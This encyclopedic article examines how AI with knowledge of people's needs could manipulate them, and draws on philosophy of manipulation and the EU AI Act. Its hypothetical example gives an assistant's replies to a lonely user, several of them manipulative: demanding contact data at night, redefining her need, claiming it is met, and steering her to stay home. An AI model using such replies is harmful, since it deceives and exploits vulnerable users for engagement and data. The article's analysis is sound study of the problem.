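# Manipulation by needs-aware AI: using knowledge of people's needs to change what they think they need

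## What needs-aware AI is and why it might manipulate people

Needs-aware AI is artificial intelligence whose design or operation takes account of what people need, as distinct from what they ask for, click on or buy. Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins called on developers to build it in *Needs and artificial intelligence* (2022). Most of their article explains the benefits of such systems, but they spend about a page warning that a system with detailed knowledge of what people need and how they go about getting it could manipulate them by changing what they believe they need or whether they believe they have it.

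Manipulation here means influencing a person by bypassing or misusing their judgement, without forcing them. Persuasion means giving them reasons or evidence they can judge for themselves. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to distinguish the two.

### Needs, wants and satisfiers

Human and Watkins use "need" for something that a system (a person, another living thing, an organisation or a society) must have for its well-being or to function well. A satisfier is a thing or activity that meets a need in a particular situation. In their example, someone needs better nutrition, and cauliflower or carrots might provide it on a given day; for someone else, or in another place, the satisfier might be bread, pizza or rice. Meeting friends and exercising are also satisfiers. One satisfier can serve several needs at once, as when dinner with friends provides both food and company, and one need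 may take several satisfiers.

The article then describes the need in the food example more narrowly, as the gap between the nutrition a person must have to stay well and the nutrition they have at the time. This is a slightly different idea, because a well-fed person still has to eat to live but has no gap at the moment. The article moves between the two senses, which does no harm for most purposes. The gap sense is more useful for thinking about manipulation, because a person can be wrong about each part of it: what they lack, how much they already have, and what would make up the difference.

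A want is something a person desires, whether or not they need it. The hungry person usually wants bread, but people sometimes want things that leave them in greater need, as Human and Watkins (2022) point out in the preprint of the same article. Ordinary speech blurs the difference between wants and needs. The companion editorial, Watkins and Human's *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example "I need coffee". The word "need" makes coffee sound necessary and without alternative, so people rule out tea and water before comparing them. Watkins and Human argue that politicians and advertisers exploit this effect, and that most people do the same on most days.

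Disciplines do not agree on a definition of need. Human and Watkins list seven definitions, including one from a philosopher (things without which someone will suffer serious harm) and one from needs assessment (a measured discrepancy between the current state and the desired one). They note at least five interpretations within health care alone. They do not choose one, and instead ask for working definitions suited to each use. That is reasonable for scholarship, but a product needs a definition, and if scholars have not settled on one, whoever builds the system has to choose it.

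### From needs-blind to needs-based systems

The article places AI systems on a range from needs-blind systems, which disregard needs in their design or operation, to needs-based systems, which put needs at the centre of both. "Needs-aware" covers everything that is not needs-blind, so the label is very broad. It would include software that stocks vending machines and gives some small weight to nutrition, as well as a hospital system that decides which patient to treat first.

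In 2022 Human and Watkins did not expect the systems under development at Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Baidu to have any direct knowledge of people's needs. They thought such systems might help people meet needs, but mostly as a side effect, because needs were not an input to the computation. That description is now slightly out of date. OpenAI announced in an April 2025 update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that the chatbot now draws on all of a user's past conversations, unless the user switches this off. By 2026 OpenAI was describing a memory that carries context from old chats into new ones and revises it over time. Google's assistant Gemini has a similar memory. Users can inspect and edit a summary of it, which includes a category covering their important relationships, according to *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency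 WAM.

None of this makes the products needs-aware in Human and Watkins's sense, because a record of what someone said is not an assessment of what they need, though it can be used to make one. A person who mentions over several months that they eat alone every evening has revealed something about a need, whatever the designers of the memory feature intended.

### The argument for a threat

Human and Watkins write that people and their tools have always shaped each other, but that older tools held almost no knowledge about the people using them. A footnote concedes that some kinds of knowledge went into those tools. The shape of a chair, for instance, reflects facts about human bodies in general, but the chair holds no record of who sits in it. Digital systems, particularly AI systems, accumulate knowledge about the people they deal with. A needs-aware system could one day hold more of it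 than any earlier technology, including unusually intimate knowledge of what people need and how they meet those needs. Human and Watkins quote the Latin saying that knowledge is power. They expect needs-aware systems to reach into most of daily life, because computing is spreading from separate devices into homes, streets and ordinary objects.

Another part of the argument is that someone trying to meet a need is in a weak position. Needs matter, more or less by definition, so that person cannot walk away from a bad bargain as easily as someone who merely wants the thing.

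The remaining premise is that whoever defines needs holds power, which other people rarely notice because the word "need" is so common. In the editorial's example, an AI system that lists a patient's options for medical care has some influence over her, but a system with permission to determine what she needs, rank those needs and pick the satisfiers has much more.

Human and Watkins conclude that needs-aware AI could manipulate people, groups, organisations and whole societies through "their perceptions of their needs and need satisfaction". They say this threat arises if developers fail to build and manage these systems in a way that is sustainable, human-centric, accountable, lawful and ethical. In their two examples, the system offers to meet a need only if the person does something else ("need X will be met but only if you do Y"), or tells the person that their need is not A but really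 B. They say social media companies already do something similar, intentionally or not, since people routinely give up some privacy to reach content that meets social wants, which many of them mistake for needs.

The premises are more independent of each other than they appear on the page. One of the page's own illustrations is an algorithm that prices access to water. Everybody needs water, so the seller can exploit the need without knowing anything about the individual buyer. The social media comparison has the same feature, since Meta, the largest social media company, is on Human and Watkins's own list of firms whose systems they did not expect to know people's needs. The comparison therefore supports the claim that needs make people easy to exploit, but gives very little support to the claim that knowledge of needs makes the exploitation worse. Knowledge could plausibly help a system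 choose whom to target. From millions of users, it might pick out the ones with an urgent need tonight, and work out which of them have nowhere else to turn and what wording each would find hard to resist. Human and Watkins hint at this but don't develop it.

A needs-aware AI could manipulate people without being right about their needs. Watkins and Human mention that the philosopher Stephen McLeod has questioned whether people can know their own needs at all, and a similar doubt would presumably apply to a machine. But to manipulate someone, the AI only has to guess reasonably well how they will react to being told "what you need is this." So it may be much easier to learn enough to manipulate people through their needs than to learn enough to serve them.

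Both examples concern a single person, and the article says little about how AI would manipulate a group or a society. The editorial's statement that "Cryptocurrency companies need national regulations" suggests one way this could happen. Anyone who accepts it has skipped over international rules, market instruments, self-regulation and public education. A widely used assistant that habitually described one policy as what the country needs could narrow what a whole electorate considers, and it might do so without stating a checkable falsehood.

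### Four forms of influence

The conditional offer and redefinition work quite differently. Redefinition changes a belief about the need. A conditional offer can leave all such beliefs alone, because it acts on the terms on which the person can meet the need. Strictly, then, Human and Watkins's first example falls outside their own phrase about perceptions. It comes back inside when the offer also hides the other ways of meeting the need, since terms bite hardest on someone who thinks there is only one supplier. (Human and Watkins do list "limiting alternatives" among the ways of overreaching.)

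The phrase also covers more than the two examples. "Need satisfaction" includes a person's belief that they have enough of something, and that belief can be false. False satisfaction means getting a person to believe that something has met their need when it has not. Human and Watkins come close to this elsewhere in the article, where they observe that an AI system might infer from someone's behaviour that they are satisfying a need when they do not experience it that way. They treat this as a measurement problem, but it becomes a way to manipulate the person if the system then persuades them that the need has been met.

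Getting a person to swap one satisfier for another is also manipulation of this kind, because it changes their beliefs about what will satisfy the need. The person still recognises the need and feels the lack, but now tries to meet it with something different. Human and Watkins call the choice of satisfiers "potentially lucrative", which makes sense because most of what companies sell is satisfiers.

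This kind of manipulation is easy to spot when the need is food. A hungry man might be told that he can have bread once he hands over his address book, that he is tired rather than hungry, that he has already eaten plenty, or that crisps will do him as much good as dinner. By the evening, he will know from his hunger that most of this is false. Needs that give slower and vaguer signals leave more room for manipulation.

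Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody. For five months she talks most evenings with an AI assistant that keeps a memory of their conversations. The memory includes the choir she sang in before the move, her sister's Sunday phone calls, two invitations from colleagues that she turned down because groups make her nervous, and the fact that she writes most around eleven at night. Assume that she does need the company of other people, although how anyone could establish that from outside is an old dispute. One night she writes that she feels lonely and asks what she should do.

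The assistant might reply, "You've said choir practice used to be the best part of your week. There's an open choir near your office on Tuesdays, and you can sit in once before you decide. Since groups make you nervous, it may help that everyone is busy singing. Would anything put you off?" This is tailored persuasion, meaning that the assistant fits the message to the person, and it draws heavily on what the assistant has stored about her. But she can check every part of it. She can look up the choir, she knows whether she liked the old one, and the assistant ends by asking for her objections.

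An AI might make a lonely user a conditional offer at eleven at night: "I can stay and talk for as long as you like tonight. Just connect your contacts and messages first." Nothing in the offer is false, but it comes when she is least likely to close the laptop and think it over, and access to her contacts and messages has no connection with her need for company. Conditions are ordinary; a baker, for example, supplies bread only to people who pay. This offer seems wrong because it uses her loneliness as leverage and because of its timing, which the AI's stored record of her makes possible.

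An AI using redefinition might tell her, "I don't think you're lonely. Groups have always worn you out, you've told me so yourself. What you need is quiet and fewer demands on you." The AI uses a true detail from the record to persuade her that she has a different need. If she accepts this, she will stop looking for company and may well feel relieved. But the same words could be good advice to somebody else. Many people are mistaken about what they need, and a friend or a doctor who corrects them is helping them.

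In false satisfaction, the AI leaves her idea of the need intact but tells her that the need has been met: "You talk every night with someone who knows your whole story. People with full diaries don't have that. You've already found the company you were missing." Assuming she needs other people and still has none nearby, this is the clearest of the four cases, because false satisfaction involves a falsehood by definition.

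In a swap of satisfiers, the assistant concedes that she still lacks company but changes the remedy: "You do need company. But Tuesday would be a cold hall full of strangers. Stay in and tell me about your day, it'll do you just as much good." Many swaps are harmless. If the choir is full, a running club might serve equally well. This swap harms her only if talking to the assistant fails to give her what the choir would have, and neither she nor the assistant can find that out that evening.

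All five replies could come from the same memory, so knowledge of her needs doesn't separate the helpful reply from the others. The most noticeable difference is how hard the claims are for her to check. She can easily look up an address or a rehearsal time, but not whether "What you need is quiet" is true. Her only evidence against that claim is her own feeling of loneliness, which the reply tells her to reinterpret. The four manipulative replies all keep her using the system or bring in data, so a system that developers had tuned for such results could start producing these replies without anybody having planned it.

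### Why they want needs-aware AI anyway

Despite their warning, Human and Watkins think that AI systems that know nothing about needs are already doing harm. Without tools for assessing needs, commercial success decides what people get from AI, and under present economic arrangements development tends towards "wants-serving machinery". The preprint adds that companies mostly pursue their own benefit, and that their users are often the product and not the customer. According to the editorial, giving up on needs would leave AI that helps people with passing wants and cravings, and meets their needs only by accident. Its stated hope is to move development "from chasing wants, to serving needs".

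There are also more positive reasons to build needs-aware AI. Developers often have to choose between serving society and yielding to commercial pressure, and a measurable account of needs would give those arguing for society's interests something definite to cite. Public bodies could direct resources by assessed need, where today they often rely on assumptions about what poor people must need. Human and Watkins also consider delay itself a threat, because developers will answer these questions by default if nobody else does.

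*Constructive Alignment* (2026) strengthens the complaint about wants by arguing that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI. If so, satisfying expressed preferences is a poor test, since it cannot distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what the person wants. Human and Watkins could cite this in support, but much of the objection also applies to their own proposal. The editorial suggests that AI systems could use measurable needs to evaluate their own performance. If needs are measured by what people say they need, a system can raise its score by changing what they say, and the newcomer who reports that she has all the company she needs would count as a success. Needs-aware AI avoids this problem only if there is a measure of need that the system cannot change by persuading people.

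### The safeguards they propose

The published article calls for policy, regulation and technical standards to include protection against manipulation, to defend human agency and other rights. It draws a comparison with lawmaking, where people do not want those who write the rules to profit from them, and says that developing the technology more slowly sometimes seems wise. The preprint gives a fuller list of recommendations. Needs-aware systems should be transparent, explainable and open to user control. Responsibility should be clearly assigned so that someone is accountable even when many parties are involved in the design. The law should cover data protection, consent and consumer protection, and should limit what needs-aware systems may do. Developers should make room for different views of what people need, without treating every view as equally valid. The preprint also favours federated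 computation, which keeps personal data in many places instead of one central store.

In the newcomer's case, federated computation would make it harder for a company to gather her conversations with everyone else's, but her own assistant would still have the record and could still send any of the five replies. Consent would help less than it might seem to, because she has good reason to agree to the memory, which makes the reply about the choir possible. Transparency about stored data, such as Gemini's summary, would show her that the system has a note that groups make her nervous, but not why that note was used in a reply advising her to stay at home. Legal limits on particular practices look more promising, at least against conditional offers, which leave evidence in the terms. But a regulator would struggle to write a rule against redefinition that did not also forbid good advice.

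Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2025) worked with participants on a needs-centred framework for AI that helps people communicate with each other. In *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, they warn that even well-intentioned designs may alter users' behaviour, and they offer designers guiding questions based on affirmative consent, a standard already applied to social media. These questions address whether a person agreed to the influence, but not whether she would recognise it when it happened.

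Human and Watkins say of their article, "We do not propose answers". They ran no experiment and report no data on manipulation and no case in which a needs-aware system manipulated anybody. Their most distinctive claim is that knowledge of needs adds to the power to influence people. Testing it would require comparing systems that have such knowledge with otherwise identical systems that lack it. They did not attempt this, so their article gives no indication of whether such knowledge would add any power, or how much.

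## How changing a person's view of their needs differs from persuading them

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable choice. They disagree about what the influences in between have in common, and about whether all of them are manipulative. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), begins with ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including exaggerating the advantages of an option, inducing guilt, nagging, threatening to withdraw a friendship, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the speaker's advice. Some of these tactics work best in secret while others are obvious, and only some involve falsehoods.

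An account of manipulation that covers secret tactics tends to miss open ones. The AI assistant in the earlier example could use both kinds on the woman who talks to it most evenings because she knows nobody in her new city, so the account we use determines which of its five replies count as manipulation.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. Influence counts as hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Someone who persuades offers arguments or incentives openly, and someone who coerces takes away the acceptable alternatives, but in both cases the other person understands what is happening and decides accordingly. A manipulated person doesn't understand what is happening, so someone else has taken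 over part of the decision. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how this works online, where the influencer uses information technology to find and exploit weaknesses in a particular person's decision-making.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk objects to the hidden-influence account of manipulation because people often manipulate each other openly. In an example he borrows from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York openly tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Defenders of the account can reply that the manipulator hides the intention, or at least keeps it deniable, even if the influence is obvious. Noggle doubts that this rescues the account, because a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing.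 The reply works better for AI products than for families, since users rarely know what a company has tuned its assistant to achieve.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation harms people by undermining their autonomy, roughly their ability to run their own lives. Susser and his co-authors hold that it does. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock answer that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically.

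Noggle proposed the trickery account in 1996. It holds that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong. A belief goes wrong if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a person's attention if she dwells on something that hardly matters to her choice. Lying is then one kind of manipulation among several. The account also explains why Iago, who fills Othello with unwarranted suspicion, is such a clear case. Supporters disagree about whose standards apply. On Noggle's original version, the manipulator must be trying to induce a state that he regards as faulty, while others say that the state must actually be faulty.

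Pressure is the main difficulty for this account. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. His threat can work without giving her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake in choosing, just as a false belief is a mistake in thinking. Manipulation in general would then be influence that works by inducing mistakes. It isn't obvious that the wife makes a mistake, though, because eating the lunch may be sensible if she believes the threat.

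Other philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation. In an early example, given by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in 1986, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it and could refuse without great difficulty, but he finds refusing awkward and gives in to keep the doctor's goodwill. The doctor does more than persuade and less than coerce, which suggests a scale with manipulation in the middle. The objection is that trickery doesn't fit on such a scale, since Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Most writers on pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. A blog series, *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, goes further and calls the scale inadequate. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account doesn't rely on the scale.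 He counts pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness in the person, which distinguishes the doctor from an employer who offers overtime pay.

Klenk's own account concerns how the influencer chooses a method. A persuader wants the other person to change her mind because she sees the reasons to, and would choose a different method if this one did not show them to her. A manipulator chooses whatever works. He may give excellent reasons if they are effective, but he does not care whether she sees any. Klenk used to call this indifference carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

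Klenk says that a picture or a display of emotion, and not only dry argument, can pass this test by helping someone recognise her reasons. The influencer does not have to care about her welfare. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine does not manipulate the people who walk past, even if he has no interest in them. Klenk accepts that his definition counts many lovers and parents as manipulators, but says that manipulation is not always wrong. His formal definition adds that the method must in fact reveal reasons for the influence not to be manipulative. Read literally, this would count an honest adviser as a manipulator if his explanation happened to confuse her, which fits badly with the rest of the account.

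The accounts also differ in how easily they apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people stay longer. It could end up with influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires a manipulator who thinks the induced belief is faulty, the algorithm may not qualify. Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, and others look at whether the designers took enough care. Klenk's account applies most easily, because a system that selects messages by their effect on time spent is indifferent to reasons in his sense.

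### The newcomer's five replies

Suppose the newcomer really needs the company of other people, and a business has tuned her assistant, without telling her, to increase the time she spends with it and the data she shares. These verdicts on the five replies then follow from the accounts.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the choir | No: she can see everything that moves her | No, if the details are true | No | Only if the system chose it purely because good advice keeps customers |
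| Conditional offer | The terms are open, but the choice of hour is not | Not on Noggle's 1996 version | Yes, aimed at her loneliness | Yes |
| Redefinition | Yes: she cannot see what the assistant left out of its summary of her | Yes | No | Yes |
| False satisfaction | Only the purpose is hidden | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swap of satisfiers | Only the purpose is hidden | Yes, by exaggerating how unpleasant the choir would be | Hardly any | Yes |

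The three manipulative replies that change what she believes about her need, or about what would meet it, count as trickery and put little or no pressure on her. The conditional offer pressures her with little or no trickery, which is another reason to treat it as a separate threat.

On three of the accounts, the choir suggestion is innocent whatever the company's motives. On Klenk's it might not be, because he would also fault a politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment but cares nothing about it. This seems too harsh a judgment of the reply, which leaves the newcomer better informed and free to ignore it. It makes more sense as a warning about the system, because an assistant that recommends the choir only to keep her subscribed would recommend staying at home as soon as that worked better.

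Suppose instead that the assistant was tuned only to give good advice, and it tells her she needs quiet because it has misread five months of conversation. If trickery is judged only by its result, the assistant has still manipulated her. On Klenk's account and Noggle's original one, it has made a mistake but hasn't manipulated her, which seems right. A friend who misjudged her in the same way would owe her an apology for the mistake, but we wouldn't call it manipulation.

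### Is an open conditional offer a fair bargain?

The conditional offer has explicit terms: company tonight in return for the newcomer's contacts and messages. Susser and his co-authors count an openly offered incentive as a form of persuasion, because it changes a person's options but leaves the choice to her. Claudia Mills, in a 1995 article, likewise prefers to reserve "manipulation" for attempts to change how people see their options, not for changes to the options themselves. On either view, the offer looks like a bargain that the newcomer can accept or refuse.

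Being open about an attempt to influence someone doesn't rule out manipulation. Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding why. She gives in during a bad week, and he gets the job. He never lied to her, and she could have refused every drink. Gorin and Klenk both call this manipulation, and they seem right, because his whole plan depends on a weakness he knows she has.

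Exploitation is a different charge. It means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen even when everything is disclosed and the person consents and gains from the deal. A seller who charges ten times the usual price for water after an earthquake exploits his customers without misleading them. Whether the assistant's offer is exploitative depends on how reasonable the price is and what else she could do. The unrelated price and the late hour both count against the offer.

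Whether this is an offer or a threat also depends on what she could expect without it. She has talked to the assistant on most evenings for five months, and it has never asked for her contacts. If it would have talked to her tonight anyway, the company is withholding something she already had until she shares them, which is closer to a threat than to an offer. If the assistant also lets her think that connecting her contacts is technically necessary, it deceives her.

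The same offer could be fair if a company made it to every new user on the same terms, on a settings page at midday, explained what it does with the data, and offered a paid version to those who decline. Some users would accept and later regret it, as people regret many purchases. The offer becomes exploitative when the system requires more in return because a user is lonely, and manipulative, in Rudinow's sense, when the system waits for an hour when the user is unlikely to refuse. Stored knowledge of the user's needs and habits makes both much easier, although a bartender could do the same with one regular customer.

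### What is different about needs

Most of these distinctions also apply to ordinary selling. Needs differ partly because calling something a need rules out alternatives before anyone has compared them, as "I need coffee" rules out tea. Watkins and Human observe that statements about needs tend to bring about the behaviour that goes with them, and suggest going a day or a week without the word "need" to see how often one relies on this. Human and Watkins italicise the noun throughout their article as a reminder that they do not mean there is no alternative.

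A claim about what someone needs is harder for the listener to assess than a suggestion. An assistant that tells the newcomer "What you need is quiet" steers her away from the choir without mentioning it. If it had said "I'd suggest a quiet evening", she would probably have compared that with going out. In Noggle's terms, the word "need" can draw her attention away from something that matters to her choice, even if the assistant says nothing false.

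The effect on later advice is probably more serious. People judge a remedy by whether it meets the need they think they have. If the newcomer believes she lacks company and feels low after an evening alone with the assistant, she has evidence that the assistant is not enough. Once she believes she needs quiet, the same evening seems like a success. She attributes her low mood to tiredness and concludes that tomorrow should be even quieter.

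Suppose a colleague invites her to dinner the following week, and the assistant points out that the restaurant is loud and that eight people are going. Both statements are true, she can check them, and they are good reasons for someone who needs quiet to decline. Someone reading only that week's messages would see ordinary persuasion. The manipulation happened earlier, in a single exchange, and her own sound reasoning has extended its effects ever since. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, which Noggle's encyclopedia entry discusses, fits this case well. Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons, rather than bypassing it, so that she falls short of what she really has reason to do.

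Other beliefs work this way too. Someone who converts a friend to a religion, or convinces her that money matters more than free time, changes how she will judge later advice. But people seem to accept correction about their needs more readily than about most other things so personal. It is strange to tell a woman that she doesn't want the coffee she has just ordered, but ordinary to tell her that she doesn't need it. People know that they can be wrong about their needs, so an outsider who contradicts them sounds plausible.

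### When a doctor says "you need B, not A"

A man who sleeps nine hours a night and wakes exhausted tells his doctor that he needs more sleep. She suspects sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and an overnight test confirms it. She tells him that he doesn't need more sleep but needs to breathe properly while asleep. Her wording has the same form as the assistant's redefinition. It also changes how he will judge later advice, because he will now care about his breathing rather than his hours in bed. So neither the wording nor the change of standard makes redefinition manipulative.

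The most obvious difference is that the doctor is right, which matters a great deal to the man's health, but she could still manipulate him. Like the doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, she could get him to accept treatment by showing how upset she would be if he refused. She could also choose her numbers for their effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that patients more often agree to an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Some philosophers defend such choices because a doctor has to put the figure one way or the other. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into each other either, but this does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door. A doctor can also give both figures. Similarly, an assistant has to choose some words to describe a user's situation, but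 that does not justify choosing the ones that keep her at home.

Manipulation in a good cause may sometimes be justified. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would say the friend acted rightly but should have used honest means if there were any. On this view, a correct judgement about what someone needs can justify manipulating them, but it is still manipulation.

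Whether the doctor's statement depended on the evidence is a better test than whether it was true. If the overnight test had come back normal, she would have told the man something else. The tuned assistant might tell the newcomer that she needs quiet whatever her record contained, as long as that kept her talking. This test applies Klenk's condition to needs, and he suggests that researchers could use causal models to find out whether an influencer meets it. They would mostly have to guess what a human adviser would have said given different evidence, but they can test software by giving the assistant altered copies of the newcomer's record. In one, groups have never made her nervous. In another, she has plenty of friends and longs for an evening alone. If the assistant recommends quiet every time, its recommendation doesn't depend on what the record says about her.

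The man can also check what the doctor says without relying on the doctor, by looking at the test results or asking for a second opinion, whereas the newcomer has no test results to consult.

The doctor's interests matter as well. If she owns part of the firm that makes the breathing machine she recommends, her diagnosis may still be correct, but the man would want to know about her stake because it affects how far he should rely on the parts of her advice that he cannot check. Telling him only that she runs a private practice would not be enough. Similarly, a general notice that an AI company is a business does little to help the newcomer. She would need to know that the company earns more, or gathers more data, on the evenings when she stays in.

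These points can be combined by asking whether the person would still accept the change in their view if they knew how it had come about. The man would still accept it after learning that his doctor had noticed some symptoms and ordered a test. The newcomer would very likely think it mattered if she learned that the system had tried several descriptions of loneliness on thousands of users and kept the one after which people talked longest.

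The question has a weakness that is clearer with a teacher than with a doctor. A student says she needs a high mark, and her teacher says she needs to learn how to construct an argument. She may disagree completely at the time and agree two years later, but the teaching helped form the judgement she now uses to approve of it. Requiring only later approval would therefore allow successful indoctrination, while requiring approval beforehand would rule out a good deal of excellent teaching. One way around this is to ask whether she accepts the method, rather than the conclusion. Both before and after the course, she could accept the teacher setting difficult essays and explaining why they were difficult, but she would probably not accept the teacher lying to her about what was in the exam.

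In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 participants ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. For some, the interface labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and revealed its hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants without this help. This suggests that many people reject influence when they can see how it works, though the participants got this information during the conversation, not after they had settled into a new belief. Every chatbot in the experiment was harmful, so the result does not show that disclosure helps people tell good advisers from bad ones. Testing that would require an honest adviser whose methods the interface described in equal detail. Some people might reject the honest adviser too, and Smith and colleagues warn that badly calibrated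 warnings can make users distrust AI in general.

### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI. Two of the bans, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation. Both have applied since February 2025, and their wording appears unchanged as of October 2026.

Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. Point (b) covers systems that exploit, by any technique, a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation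 must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

Point (a) is close to the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, while point (b) resembles Rudinow's idea of playing on a weakness. Distorting people's behaviour can be enough to fall under the bans even without that aim, so companies cannot escape them simply by saying they never meant to do it. In its February 2025 guidelines on the bans, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission says that a system may fall under point (a) even if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anybody intending it.

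The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the Commission considers transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people accurate information and leaves them able to assess it and choose freely. By this standard, the choir suggestion is plainly lawful, and so would be the doctor's advice if an AI system gave it. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, also protect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards. They add that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

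In its guidelines, the Commission describes a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It considers the chatbot lawful because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. Philosophers who define manipulation by its method would still call this manipulation. But the Act concerns harmful manipulation, so a company that could show it had correctly identified its users' needs would have a strong defence, however it had influenced them.

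The Commission says that loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation under point (b), since anybody can feel lonely, though exploiting it through manipulative or deceptive techniques may still fall under point (a). Unless point (b) protects the newcomer for another reason, such as her age or a disability, she has to rely on point (a). Point (a) may not cover the openly stated conditional offer, because it is doubtful that an offer with clear terms is a manipulative technique. Data protection law fits that offer better. Under Article 7(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation, anyone judging whether a person consented freely must take the utmost account of whether a company made its service conditional on data that it did not need for that service.

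Redefinition and false satisfaction are easier to describe as manipulative or deceptive techniques, but a changed belief about a need does not by itself breach point (a). If the newcomer decides that she needs quiet but carries on as before, the assistant has altered her view of herself without distorting any decision. If she then turns down the colleague's dinner because of that belief, she has made a decision she would not otherwise have made. One missed dinner isn't significant harm, but a year of them might be, and under the recitals harm can build up over time.

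Authorities can act before that year has passed, because reasonably likely harm is enough. They could act on good evidence that an assistant persuades lonely users that they do not need company, and that users persuaded of this tend to become isolated and ill. Evidence would be much harder to get in an individual case. Someone would have to show that the newcomer would have gone to the dinner if the assistant had not changed her mind about what she needs. The obvious witness is the newcomer, but she now believes she stayed at home because she needed the rest.

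## Earlier disputes over who decides what people and societies need

When the newcomer's assistant tells her that she needs quiet, it can be wrong only if there is a fact about what she needs. Long before AI assistants existed, philosophers, economists and sociologists argued about whether such facts exist and who gets to declare them. They mostly had welfare states, doctors and advertisers in mind.

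### Can a person be wrong about a need?

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that "she needs X" is always incomplete, because it doesn't say what she needs X for. On his view, the newcomer could be wrong about whether a choir would cheer her up, but her need for one matters no more than the goal it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* summarises David Wiggins's reply that some needs already include their purpose, because they are needs for whatever a person must have to avoid harm. If someone says that a baby needs its nappy changed, it would be bizarre to ask what for.

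If Wiggins is right, people can be badly mistaken about their needs. What someone wants depends on what is in her head, but what she needs depends on the way the world is. *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (Gough, 2014) explains this with the example of a diabetic, who needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. Wiggins gives most moral weight to a need when going without does serious harm, the need can hardly change, and the thing needed has almost no substitute.

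In *A theory of human need*, Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) developed the most detailed theory of this kind. They argue that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, because nobody can take a proper part in any way of life without them. They define serious harm as being unable to pursue one's own idea of a good life, so even a contented person can be seriously harmed. They derive a longer list of needs from health and autonomy, including clean water, protective housing and significant primary relationships.

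On Doyal and Gough's theory, an assistant would be wrong to tell the newcomer that human company doesn't matter to her. A clever assistant would instead tell her that she has enough company already, or that something else is troubling her now. Doyal and Gough think that needs have thresholds beyond which more brings no further benefit, and they suggest setting these by the best results that any country achieves. That may work for nutrition across a population, but it gives very little guidance on whether a woman who speaks to her sister every Sunday and has turned down two invitations has enough company.

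In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review with the same title as the book it discusses, the philosopher Kate Soper points out that if a theory of universal needs includes only abstract goals, few people will object to it, but it will not help anyone make policy. If the theory is more specific about what people must have, critics can object that it presents one culture's habits as human nature. An AI adviser's advice must be specific to be useful, so it will usually go well beyond what a theory of universal needs can support.

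### How people find out what they need

Stephen McLeod, whom Watkins and Human cite as a sceptic, argues in *Knowledge of Need* (2011) that people can know their own needs, but not by feeling them. For example, a man on a long country walk sees a pub and says he needs a drink. He feels thirst and infers the need from it, usually correctly. But if he knows he is taking a medicine that makes people thirsty when they don't need to drink, he has a good reason to discount the feeling.

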